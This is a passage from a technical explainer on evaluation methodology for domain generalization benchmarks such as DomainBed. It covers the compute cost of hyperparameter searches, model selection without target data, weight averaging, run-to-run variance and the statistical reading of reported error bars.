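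Each DomainBed repetition redoes the hyperparameter search, so the error bars include variation from that search. Many papers instead fix the hyperparameters and rerun only the training with new seeds, which leaves this variation out of their error bars and usually makes them smaller. DomainBed's error bars are still only a rough estimate of the uncertainty, because they come from three repetitions.

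### Counting the runs

Testing one method on one four-domain dataset takes 4 targets × 20 settings × 3 repetitions = 240 networks. Leave-one-domain-out validation takes more, because it scores each setting on source domains held out of training. If sketches are the target, for example, three extra networks each train on two of the other domains (photos, paintings and cartoons) and are scored on the third.

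That looks like three extra networks per target, or twelve in all. But the network trained on photos and paintings also serves when cartoons are the target and sketches are the held-out source. Six networks are therefore enough, one for each pair of domains left out, and the total is

$$\left(4+\binom{4}{2}\right)\times 20\times 3=600$$

By default, DomainBed's sweep script tests on every single domain and every pair of domains, with 20 hyperparameter settings, three repetitions and 20% of each domain held back. This makes 600 jobs for PACS. The option `--single_test_envs` drops the pairs and leaves 240 jobs. It suits anyone using only training-domain validation, which doesn't need the other 360 networks. The script prints the number of jobs and asks for confirmation before it starts, while the `dummy` launcher only lists the commands.

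The published totals fit this rule less well. Over all seven DomainBed datasets, the rule gives 88 combinations of left-out domains, or 5,280 networks per method. That makes 47,520 networks for the nine methods in the first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper, which reported 45,900. The difference of 1,620 is exactly the number of runs for pairs of domains in Colored MNIST, so they may have left those runs out of the count. For the fourteen methods in the 2021 version, the rule gives 73,920 networks, but the paper reports 58,000. The reason for this larger gap is unclear.

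Cha and colleagues divided 58,000 networks by fourteen methods and concluded that DomainBed needs about 4,142 per method. The sweep script would launch 5,280 per method by default. For the four datasets alone, it would launch 2,400 with leave-one-domain-out validation and 960 without it.

### Smaller searches

Few groups can train that many networks for every method they compare, and the README of Facebook Research's *DomainBed* (2020) explains how to shrink the sweep. Its example uses five hyperparameter settings and one repetition, which takes 20 networks per method on VLCS, or 50 if pairs of domains are also held out. However, a single repetition gives no standard error.

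Other papers train even fewer networks. Gupta and Sethi trained 384 on the four datasets, or 24 per target domain, to cover all the methods and repetitions they compared. DomainBed trains almost as many, 20, for one method in one repetition.

Cha and colleagues designed their grid to replace the full search with one that needs less computation. It has 3 learning rates × 3 dropout values × 2 weight decays = 18 settings. They searched only in the first repetition and reused the best settings in the other two. Their five datasets have 22 target domains in total, which gives 18 × 22 = 396 networks, the number they report.

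They compare this with 4,142 networks and describe it as a cut to about a tenth. That total also covers the two MNIST datasets and leave-one-domain-out validation, so the comparison overstates the grid's saving. With the same five datasets and no leave-one-domain-out validation, DomainBed needs 22 × 20 × 3 = 1,320 networks. The grid needs 440 including the two later repetitions, which is about two thirds fewer.

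The next table gives the approximate training time for each design, based on Cha and colleagues' timings. Training one network per target domain took them about 4 hours for PACS or VLCS, 8 for OfficeHome and 8.5 for TerraIncognita on a Tesla P40, a graphics processor from 2016. Current hardware is much faster, so the ratios between the rows are more useful than the hours. The first row assumes that a network with two source domains takes two thirds as long to train as one with three.

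| Design for one method | Networks per dataset | Hours for PACS | Hours for all four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 settings, 3 repetitions, with leave-one-domain-out validation | 600 | about 480 | about 2,900 |
| 20 settings, 3 repetitions | 240 | 240 | 1,470 |
| 18 settings once, winners reused in 2 more repetitions | 80 | 80 | 490 |
| default settings, 3 repetitions | 12 | 12 | 74 |

Cha and colleagues reran ERM with their grid, which takes less compute to search, and got a different baseline from DomainBed's. They also compared their ERM result with SWAD, their own method, which averages the network's weights over many training steps.

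| Dataset | ERM, DomainBed's search | ERM, smaller grid | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 44.0% | 46.5% |

ERM's average rose by 0.9 points, from 63.3% to 64.2%, which they take as evidence that their search is effective as well as fast. But most of the gain comes from DomainNet, where they probably also trained ERM for 15,000 steps. On the other four datasets the average rose by only 0.3 points, and accuracy on PACS fell by 1.3 points. The results support only the weaker claim that a third of the computation gives ERM about the same accuracy on these four datasets.

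The choice of baseline also changes SWAD's lead over ERM. On PACS, SWAD leads DomainBed's ERM by 2.6 points and the rerun by 3.9. On TerraIncognita, it leads DomainBed's ERM by 3.9 points and the rerun by 2.2. SWAD is ahead either way, but a method with a one-point lead over one baseline could easily trail the other.

### Recommended settings without a search

Cha and colleagues did almost no hyperparameter search for SWAD. They trained it with a learning rate of 0.00005, 32 images per domain, and no dropout or weight decay, which are DomainBed's defaults. They chose two of SWAD's own three hyperparameters on PACS and used those values for every dataset. They set the third to 1.2 for VLCS and 1.3 for the other datasets.

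Using recommended settings takes little compute, is easy to reproduce, and removes the randomness of a hyperparameter search. But the comparison then depends on where the settings came from. If someone chose them by looking at test accuracy on PACS, a later paper that adopts them for PACS has indirectly used the target domain. DomainBed's defaults suit ERM with a ResNet-50, but they may suit another method or backbone badly. If a paper tunes a new method and leaves ERM on the defaults, part of any gain may come from the tuning.

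### Other ways of splitting and testing

Many papers don't use DomainBed's splits. The restyling experiments by Cappio Borlino and colleagues, for example, followed older conventions, which differ by dataset.

| Choice | DomainBed | Cappio Borlino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PACS split | random 80/20, new in each repetition | official training and validation sets |
| OfficeHome split | random 80/20, new in each repetition | random 90/10, new in each run |
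| VLCS split | random 80/20, new in each repetition | fixed 70/30, then random 90/10 within the 70% |
| Test images, PACS and OfficeHome | 80% of the target domain | the whole target domain |
| Test images, VLCS | 80% of the target domain | the fixed 30% of the target domain |
| Backbone | ResNet-50 | AlexNet or ResNet-18 |
| Training | Adam, 5,000 steps | stochastic gradient descent, 30,000 steps |
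| Learning rate | searched | fixed at 0.001 |
| Repetitions | 3 | 3 |

A 90/10 split gives the network an eighth more training images than an 80/20 split. For the art domain of OfficeHome, that means about 34 images per class instead of 30. The extra images should raise accuracy a little, if at all. The validation set is half the size, so the choice between similar models becomes noisier.

Under the VLCS convention, the network trains on 63% of each source domain (90% of 70%) instead of 80%. The test set is also much smaller. Caltech101 has about 425 test images, compared with 1,132 in DomainBed, so one misclassified image lowers accuracy by 0.24 points instead of 0.09, and two images can account for a half-point difference between methods.

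Testing on the whole target domain instead of 80% of it shouldn't change the expected score, since DomainBed picks its 80% at random, but every repetition then tests on the same images. The official PACS splits likewise keep the training images the same across repetitions. Both usually reduce the spread between repetitions, but neither makes the average a more reliable estimate of performance on other sketches or photos.

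The PACS splits have spread partly because they come with the data. *How to Install Datasets*, a guide for the Dassl toolbox, lists a folder of splits next to the PACS images, and the toolbox downloads both automatically. Two researchers who use PACS can easily end up with different training sets if they installed different toolboxes.

Of the choices in the table, using a ResNet-18 probably makes the largest difference. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM was about five points less accurate with it than with a ResNet-50, averaged over the four datasets. Cappio Borlino and colleagues also trained plain ERM with a ResNet-18, so comparing their accuracy with DomainBed's gives a rough estimate of the combined effect of the other choices. The results are close on PACS (78.5% for Cappio Borlino and colleagues, 79.1% for DomainBed) but differ by 3.3 points on OfficeHome (63.3% and 60.0%).

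The 3.3-point gap on OfficeHome, with the same method and type of backbone, is larger than most of the gains reported for new methods. The split alone is unlikely to explain it. The optimizer, the longer training and the milder image changes (flips and crops only) are more likely causes, and DomainBed's own ResNet-18 scored 61.0% without any image changes. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so the cause is still uncertain.

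### Descriptions that drift

The DomainBed paper and code use "trial" differently, which can easily cause errors. In the paper, a trial is one of the 20 hyperparameter settings. In the code, `n_trials` is the number of repetitions (3), and `n_hparams` is the number of settings. Facebook Research's README also uses "trials" for the repetitions.

DomainBed divides the data three times and tries 20 hyperparameter settings on each division. Someone who reads the paper and then the code can easily mix up these two numbers. A description such as "20 train-validation splits, repeated three times" is wrong because it implies 60 divisions of the data and no hyperparameter search. Both procedures train the same number of networks, so checking the number of runs won't reveal the mistake.

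DomainBed's sweep script goes through every combination of training domains in order, so Cha and colleagues are also slightly wrong to write that its random search includes the choice of training domains.

The code can also change over time. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021), which tests a new method against 18 others in DomainBed, notes that the published code and seeds don't reproduce the published results, because the code draws different hyperparameters. A change in how the code generates random numbers could cause this, since the same seed would then produce different settings. The example code in the 2021 DomainBed paper appears to draw all hyperparameters from one random generator, whereas Zhang and Zhang's copy gives each hyperparameter its own generator, seeded by the hyperparameter's name.

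Scores can change even when the same people rerun the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM scores fell from 67.5% to 66.5% on OfficeHome and from 47.2% to 46.1% on TerraIncognita between the two versions of their paper, although the described procedure was the same. Anyone who needs the exact published figures should run the code version named in the 2021 paper, commit 7df6f06. For a new comparison, rerunning the baseline with the same code as the new method is safer than copying the baseline's score from the paper.

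## Choosing a model without looking at the test domain

For each target domain, DomainBed's search trains 20 networks and records about 17 checkpoints of each, so the experimenter has to pick one model out of roughly 340. In ordinary machine learning, the experimenter can simply hold back some images from the same distribution as the test set and pick the model that labels the most of them correctly. This isn't possible in domain generalization, because the only labelled images available for choosing a model come from the source domains.

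No rule that uses only source images can pick the best model for every possible target. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* proves this with a short argument. Suppose one checkpoint labels an image "horse" and another labels it "dog". One possible target domain contains only that image with the label "horse", and another contains only that image with the label "dog". The source images are the same in both cases, so the rule picks the same checkpoint in both and is wrong in one. Real targets are less extreme, and a rule can work well on them, but only if the target resembles the sources in some way that the rule relies on.

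Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its hyperparameters. They also complain that some researchers don't explain how they chose theirs, so readers can't rule out that they used the test data.

### Three ways to choose

When sketches are the target in PACS, training-domain validation picks the network and checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the 20% of photos, paintings and cartoons that DomainBed held back, 1,211 images in all. This works if the model that is best on new photos, paintings and cartoons is also the best on sketches. Implementations weight the three domains slightly differently. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe pooling the images, which gives cartoons 39% of the weight and photos 28%, while *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection* gives each domain's accuracy equal weight.

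Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task by testing networks on a domain they were not trained on. For each hyperparameter setting, it trains extra networks, each without one of the three source domains, and measures each network's accuracy on the domain left out of its training. The setting with the best average accuracy is used to train a final network on all three source domains, and that network's accuracy on the target domain is the published score. The method assumes that source and target domains come from one larger population, so that transfer between known domains predicts transfer to a new one, but three domains are a very small sample of any population.

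Oracle selection chooses a model using labelled images from the target domain, here 785 sketches that are not used in the final test. It needs no assumption about the shift, but it breaks the rules of the task. DomainBed limits access to the target by training for a fixed number of steps and checking target accuracy only once per hyperparameter setting, at the last checkpoint. That allows 20 checks instead of 340 and rules out early stopping. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried limiting the number of labelled target images, but the results varied too much. They say that oracle selection is not a valid way to benchmark, and they ask anyone who reports oracle results to label them as such and state the limit on access.

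### The effect on ERM's score

The table gives ERM's accuracy in DomainBed under each selection method. The last two rows compare the effect of the selection method with that of the training algorithm.

| | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 77.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 77.2% | 83.0% | 65.7% | 41.4% |
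| Oracle selection | 77.6% | 86.7% | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| Range over the three selection methods (ERM only) | 0.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 11.6 |
| Range over the fourteen algorithms (training-domain validation only) | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

On TerraIncognita, the selection method affects accuracy more than the choice of algorithm. Compared with training-domain validation, oracle selection raises ERM's accuracy by 6.9 points and leave-one-domain-out validation lowers it by 4.7, while no algorithm differs from ERM by more than 3.9 points under training-domain validation. The worst algorithm with oracle selection (50.5%) scores higher than the best one with training-domain validation (48.6%), so a TerraIncognita score means little unless you know the selection method. On VLCS and OfficeHome, the selection method hardly changes ERM's accuracy.

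The selection method also affects how algorithms compare. Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, beats ERM on TerraIncognita by 1.8 points with training-domain validation, 1.4 with oracle selection and 7.3 with leave-one-domain-out validation. A paper that used only leave-one-domain-out validation could truthfully report a large gain for Mixup, but most of that gain comes from an unlucky choice of ERM models.

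On OfficeHome, oracle selection did slightly worse than training-domain validation, which shows that DomainBed's limit on oracle selection has some effect. Under that limit, only the last checkpoint of each network can be selected, even if an earlier one was better.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's larger PACS search, with 100 hyperparameter settings instead of 20, changed the three scores by different amounts:

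| PACS, ERM | 20 settings | 100 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Oracle selection | 86.7% | 88.0% |

The larger search didn't help training-domain validation, but it raised the oracle score by 1.3 points and widened its lead over training-domain validation from 1.2 to 2.8 points. With more candidates, some will happen to suit sketches or paintings unusually well, and finding them requires target labels. An oracle score therefore depends on how many models were evaluated on the target domain, and a paper that reports an oracle score should give that number.

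Zhang and colleagues doubted that oracle selection is fair, even though every algorithm gets the same help. They reported that their NICO++ dataset reduces the unfairness that leaked target knowledge causes in model selection. DomainBed's results give a rough measure of this unfairness for the datasets here. The table shows the accuracy gained by switching from training-domain validation to the oracle, across all fourteen algorithms.

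| Dataset | Average gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.3 | −1.6 | 2.4 |
| PACS | 1.7 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| OfficeHome | −0.2 | −1.3 | 1.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 5.7 | 2.9 | 9.8 |

The gains differ between algorithms. On TerraIncognita, the MMD algorithm gained 9.8 points and IRM gained 2.9, so MMD went from 5.4 points behind IRM to 1.5 ahead. Some of this is noise between runs, but a difference of nearly seven points between the two gains is hard to explain by noise alone.

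*Moment Alignment* (2025), which proposes a new training method, defends oracle selection. It reports oracle-selected scores in its main text and training-domain scores in an appendix, arguing that nobody would deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the place where it will run. That is a fair description of practice, but someone with 785 labelled sketches could also train on them, so the relevant baseline is a network trained on those sketches rather than an ERM network that never saw one. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps training-domain validation to avoid leaking test information, though it questions whether this is the best way to choose a model.

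### Does holding out a whole domain help?

Across the four datasets and fourteen algorithms in DomainBed, leave-one-domain-out validation gave a lower score than training-domain validation in 46 of 56 cases and a higher one in 7. This is surprising because leave-one-domain-out validation seems to imitate the real test more closely.

In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with the same 64 hyperparameter settings for each target domain in VLCS and OfficeHome, and measured the target accuracy of every one. On average, the setting chosen by training-domain validation was 0.9 points less accurate than the best of the 64, and the one chosen by leave-one-domain-out validation was 2.1 points less accurate. The median setting was between 2.8 and 9.5 points below the best, so training-domain validation achieved most of the possible improvement over the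 median setting.

Zaveri then used these results to design a combined rule. It keeps the 16 settings with the best training-domain validation accuracy and, among those, picks the one with the highest score

$$R(c)=\bar A(c)-\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\big(A_e(c)-\bar A(c)\big)^2}$$

A_e(c) is the accuracy of setting c on source domain e when e is held out, Ā(c) is the average over the m source domains, and the square root is their standard deviation. The rule selects settings with high and even accuracy across the held-out source domains. Zaveri fixed the rule before testing it on two further datasets, TerraIncognita and SVIRO, which has ten domains. It gained 0.4 points on TerraIncognita, where two locations improved and two got worse, and lost 0.3 on SVIRO. The average change was +0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. In all 14 target domains, the setting chosen by the rule had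 a better R than the one chosen by training-domain validation, but it had higher target accuracy in only five.

One likely reason is that the extra networks train on two domains while the final network trains on three. The best learning rate for photos and paintings may not be the best for photos, paintings and cartoons. Another is that an average over three held-out domains is noisy, so picking the highest of many averages favours settings that scored well by chance. Zaveri lists both as possible explanations but didn't test them separately. The study used a mostly frozen network and short training runs of 200 steps, so its exact numbers may not carry over to DomainBed, but its results agree with DomainBed's. Leave-one-domain-out validation also needs 600 networks per method and dataset instead of 240, and these results don't justify the extra training on the four datasets.

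### Target accuracy swings during training

Choosing a checkpoint within one training run is a separate difficulty. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained ERM networks on TerraIncognita with location L38 as the target. During training, validation accuracy on the source locations hardly moved, while accuracy on L38 swung widely. Peak validation accuracy was therefore almost useless for predicting a checkpoint's accuracy on L38.

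They measured this with the Spearman rank correlation between validation accuracy and target accuracy over the checkpoints of a run. It is 1 if both accuracies put the checkpoints in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table shows their results averaged over each dataset's four targets. The second column is for networks with averaged weights, explained below.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Averaged weights |
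|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| VLCS | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| OfficeHome | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.17 | 0.73 |

For an ordinary network, validation accuracy is a weak guide to test-domain accuracy on all four datasets. The lowest single value was 0.03, for location L46 in TerraIncognita. Near-copies of training images in that dataset's validation set may contribute to this low value, since they keep validation accuracy high regardless of what the network has learned about animals.

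Cha and colleagues saw a slightly different pattern on PACS, where ERM reached its best validation accuracy in under six passes through the data, or about 500 of the 5,000 steps, and the validation accuracies then fluctuated a lot. They plotted each source domain separately, which probably makes the curves rougher, because the photo validation set has only 334 images. Either way, many checkpoints end up nearly tied.

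*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection* measured how many checkpoints nearly tie on validation accuracy in 540 training runs on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, with 51 checkpoints each. On average, about four checkpoints per run were within half a point of the best validation accuracy, and about ten were within one point. The paper's rule picks the checkpoint within half a point of the best whose predicted probabilities are most reliable on the source domains. In 264 runs, this was a different checkpoint from the usual one. Mean target accuracy barely changed, but target accuracy fell by a point or more in 76 of those runs, even though the two checkpoints were within half a point of each other in validation.

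### Averaging the weights

If single checkpoints are erratic, one answer is to stop choosing between them and average them. Write θ_t for the network's weights after step t. The averaged network has the weights

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t$$

and the methods differ in how they set the start t_s and the end t_e.

Arpit and colleagues average the network's weights from step 100 until training stops. At each checkpoint they measure the validation accuracy of the averaged network instead of the current one, and they pick the checkpoint where it is highest. This raised the correlation between validation accuracy and test-domain accuracy on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. It didn't help on VLCS, and for PACS photos the correlation fell from 0.09 to −0.38. Part of the improvement may come from averaged networks changing smoothly during training, so that both accuracies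 rise together.

SWAD, the method of Cha and colleagues, checks the validation loss often during training and uses it to set the window. Averaging starts when the loss has stopped improving for three checks in a row. It ends when the loss has stayed well above its starting value for six checks, a sign that the network is overfitting. Every step in between goes into the average. Cha and colleagues tested these choices one at a time:

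| Steps included in the average | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1,000 steps, one in every 100 | 86.5% | 76.7% |
| Last 1,000 steps, every step | 86.6% | 76.9% |
| Window set by validation loss, one in every 100 | 86.5% | 78.0% |
| Window with the best validation accuracy, every step | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| Window set by validation loss, every step (SWAD) | 87.1% | 78.9% |

These networks trained on 60% of the source images instead of 80%, so their scores are lower than SWAD's published ones. The window adds about two points on VLCS and much less on PACS. Searching directly for the window with the best validation accuracy did slightly worse than SWAD on both datasets, which Cha and colleagues attribute to overfitting the validation set.

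They call SWAD free of model selection. That is a bit generous, since it still depends on validation images and has three settings of its own, but it does remove the choice of a single checkpoint. The simpler average gets similar results:

| Arpit and colleagues' runs, ResNet-50 | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.4% | 77.1% | 66.6% | 48.3% |
| Averaged weights | 87.5% | 78.2% | 70.6% | 50.3% |
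| Six ERM networks combined | 87.6% | 78.5% | 70.8% | 49.2% |
| Six averaged networks combined | 88.6% | 79.1% | 72.5% | 52.3% |

Averaging adds 1.1 to 4.0 points to ERM and scores within a point of SWAD on every dataset. The last two rows are ensembles, which combine the predictions of six networks. They need six times the computation at test time, so comparing their scores with a single network's isn't fair.

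Cha and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that ERM stops near the edge of a low-loss region, where a small shift in the data raises the loss, and that averaging moves the network towards the middle. Arpit and colleagues argue that an averaged network behaves much like an ensemble of its checkpoints, which cancels some of their individual errors. Both explanations may well be true.

Averaging doesn't help choose between separate training runs. Arpit and colleagues found that validation accuracy ranked independently trained networks poorly on PACS and TerraIncognita, with or without averaging. Zaveri, however, found rank correlations of 0.81 on VLCS and 0.94 on OfficeHome between validation and target accuracy. The two studies used different datasets and also compared different kinds of candidates. Zaveri's 64 settings included learning rates that differed by a factor of up to 300, while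 Arpit and colleagues fixed the learning rate and batch size and varied only dropout, weight decay and the random seed. Validation accuracy can probably weed out bad settings but can't rank good ones.

### Target information that enters unannounced

Oracle selection is a problem mainly when a paper doesn't disclose it. According to *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021), researchers traditionally selected models on the whole of the unseen domain. Older scores in a comparison table may therefore be oracle scores, with no limit on how many times researchers evaluated models on the target domain.

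The simplest leak is early stopping on test accuracy, where the experimenter ends training when accuracy on the target domain peaks. Signs of this are a paper that describes no validation split, or training lengths that differ between target domains without a reason. If the code is public, readers can check which accuracy it uses to decide when to save a model.

Reporting the checkpoint with the highest target accuracy in each run also uses the test domain to choose the model. If target accuracy at 17 checkpoints varies randomly around 46% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the 17 will average about 49.6%, a gain of 3.6 points by chance. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real gain would be smaller. Choosing the baseline's checkpoint the same way doesn't fully fix the comparison, because a method with a standard deviation of 3 points would gain 5.4. Phrases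 such as "best accuracy" can be signs of this practice, as can a score that matches the highest point of a plotted test curve.

A paper's ERM score can also suggest whether it used oracle selection. With a ResNet-50 and training-domain validation, ERM scored between 46.1% and 48.3% on TerraIncognita in the experiments of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Cha and colleagues, and Arpit and colleagues. If a paper's own ERM scores 53% with the same backbone, it probably used oracle selection. The comparison is more misleading if the paper copies the 46.1% from DomainBed and selects only its new method on the target, because plain ERM selected the same way would appear to improve on that baseline by about seven points.

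Settings tuned on the target in earlier work are the hardest to spot, because the final experiment can follow every rule. Arpit and colleagues start averaging at step 100, which they chose after comparing seven starting points by test accuracy on PACS and TerraIncognita. The harm here is probably small, since the method also gained 4.0 points on OfficeHome and 1.1 on VLCS, which were not part of that comparison. Readers can find such cases by tracing each fixed setting back to the experiment that justified it and checking what that experiment measured. If a plot shows accuracy on the benchmark's target domains for several values of a setting, and the paper uses the best value, the setting was tuned on the target.

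The same can happen to a selection rule. In a follow-up analysis, Zaveri compared ten rules on four datasets, picking the rule with the best target results on three datasets and testing it on the fourth. Compared with plain training-domain validation, the picked rules lost 1.9 points on VLCS and 0.3 on SVIRO, and gained 0.2 on each of OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. A rule that does well on the datasets used to design it still needs to be tested on one that played no part in its design.

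## Variation between runs and how many runs a comparison needs

Two researchers can follow the same protocol, choose their models using only source images, and still get different scores, because training involves random choices. In DomainBed, ERM's accuracy on TerraIncognita has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points between repetitions. Ten of the thirteen other algorithms differ from ERM by less than two points on that benchmark.

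### What changes between repetitions

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the main sources of variation on five tasks, including image classification, image segmentation and language tasks. For each source, they changed one random choice 200 times and kept everything else fixed. For hyperparameter tuning, they ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 settings each. The table lists their results and what each source means on PACS.

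| What changes | On PACS | Variance in Bouthillier and colleagues' tests | New in each DomainBed repetition? | New when a paper only retrains its best setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| initial weights | the new final layer (the rest of the backbone always starts from the same ImageNet weights) | usually less than half that of the data sample | yes | yes |
| batch order | which images share a training step | about the same as initial weights | yes | yes |
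| data split | which 80% of each domain trains or tests the network | largest | yes | sometimes |
| hyperparameter draw | the random settings in the search | about the same as initial weights, on average | yes | no |

Random crops and dropout change between runs as well.

Their ranking may not carry over to the four datasets, because they trained and tested on images from the same distribution. They found that the effect of the data sample came mostly from the limited size of the test set. Camera location L46, where ERM scored 35.7%, provides a check. If errors on its roughly 4,700 test images were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.7 points on a fresh set of images. DomainBed's repetitions share most of their test images, which lowers the figure to about 0.3. The measured standard deviation between repetitions was about 6.8 points. Near-identical frames make the test set less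 informative than its size suggests, but not by enough to explain the difference, so most of the variation must come from differences between the trained networks. DomainBed changes the other sources of variation all at once, so its results can't show which one matters most.

Every repetition uses the same pretrained backbone weights, so no paper's error bars include variation from pretraining. Teney and colleagues' results on tissue slides differed widely between pretraining seeds, which suggests that this omission could matter.

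### What a paper's "seeds" cover

A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator. "We report the mean over three seeds" can mean that the researchers repeated the whole experiment three times, including the hyperparameter search, as DomainBed does, or only that they trained the same configuration three times. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) use the second approach for a benchmark of video, audio and sensor data in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* They try the default hyperparameters and ten random settings, pick the best by training-domain validation, retrain it with two more seeds, and report the average of all three runs. Cha and colleagues use a similar procedure with their smaller grid for the image datasets.

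Such a score depends on one hyperparameter search. If the search happened to pick a poor learning rate, all three runs share it, and their close agreement says nothing about the error. Bouthillier and colleagues put this in a formula. If σ² is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs that share a fixed choice, the variance of the average over k runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

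The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, a hundred runs are about as informative as two independent ones.

In their experiments, changing only the initial weights was equivalent to at most about two fully independent runs, however many times they retrained. Changing the data sample, with or without the weights, helped more. Changing everything except the hyperparameter search was equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. A hundred runs of this kind took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when every run had its own search. For a group without the compute for repeated searches, using a new data split with every seed is therefore an improvement that takes little extra compute.

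### Three meanings of ±

The number after the ± sign in a results table can be one of three quantities. Write x₁ to x_n for the scores of n repetitions and x̄ for their mean. The standard deviation s estimates how far a single repetition falls from the mean, and the standard error (SE) estimates how far the mean itself may be off:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}\qquad\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

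With three repetitions, the standard deviation is 1.73 times the standard error.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report standard errors, so ERM's 46.1±1.8 on TerraIncognita corresponds to the standard deviation of 3.1 given above. Jin, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization through the Lens of Angular Invariance*, report standard deviations over three runs with different splits. They also copy results for thirteen algorithms and one ERM row from DomainBed into their table, including the ± values. The ± values are therefore standard deviations in their own rows and standard errors in the copied ones, which makes their method look less stable than it is.

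The third quantity is the spread over test domains, which is the standard deviation of the four target accuracies. *DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports it in a separate column, and for ERM on PACS it is 7.0. It measures how much a method's accuracy varies across domains, not how uncertain the result is, so it would still be about 7 after a thousand repetitions.

A low spread can be a sign of robustness, and Song and colleagues argue for reading it that way, but a method can also lower its spread by getting worse on photos. If ERM's photo accuracy fell from 97.2% to 92.2% and nothing else changed, its spread would fall from 7.0 to 5.0 and its average would drop by more than a point.

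Their table also has a ± figure, described as the standard deviation over trials. For ERM on PACS it is ±0.6, although DomainBed gives ±0.2 for the same mean of 85.5%. DomainBed's per-domain results, which *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reprints, suggest where the larger number comes from. The standard errors for art, cartoon, photo and sketch are 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 1.0, which average 0.6. The same calculation reproduces the ± for CORAL on both PACS (0.6) and VLCS (0.7). The figure is apparently an average of four standard errors, which is neither the standard deviation over trials nor the standard error of the PACS average. If the four errors were independent, the standard error of the PACS average would be

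$$\frac{\sqrt{0.4^2+0.6^2+0.3^2+1.0^2}}{4}\approx 0.3$$

which is much closer to DomainBed's 0.2. Errors in different domains partly cancel in an average, and averaging the standard errors ignores this.

It is worth checking what ± means before using it. If a paper doesn't define the sign but includes a row copied from DomainBed, ± in that row means what it does in DomainBed, though it may mean something else in the other rows.

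### Testing whether a difference is larger than the noise

A t statistic divides the difference between two means by the standard error of that difference:

$$t=\frac{\bar x_A-\bar x_B}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}}$$

With three repetitions per method, a difference is significant at the usual 5% level if t is above 2.78 or below −2.78. This threshold is higher than the 1.96 used with many repetitions because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard error. It applies when both methods vary about equally between runs. If one varies much more than the other, the threshold rises to as much as 4.30.

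The table uses three of DomainBed's results under training-domain validation as examples. The SagNet method randomizes image style during training. The last column gives the range of true differences compatible with the data.

| Comparison with ERM | Scores | Difference | t | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL on PACS | 86.2±0.3 and 85.5±0.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 | −0.3 to 1.7 |
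| SagNet on TerraIncognita | 48.6±1.0 and 46.1±1.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 | −3.2 to 8.2 |
| CORAL on OfficeHome | 68.7±0.3 and 66.5±0.3 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |

SagNet's 2.5-point difference from ERM on TerraIncognita is the largest in the table but the least statistically significant. With only three repetitions, the interval is so wide that SagNet could be eight points better than ERM or three points worse, so the lack of significance doesn't show that there is no effect.

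CORAL's lead over ERM on PACS is typical of gains that look solid in a table because the error bars don't overlap. Later experiments gave conflicting results. *Common Principal Component Networks* reran both methods and got 82.9% for CORAL and 84.1% for ERM, which put CORAL 1.2 points behind. In Rai and Kurmi (2026), *Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition*, CORAL was 2.4 points ahead.

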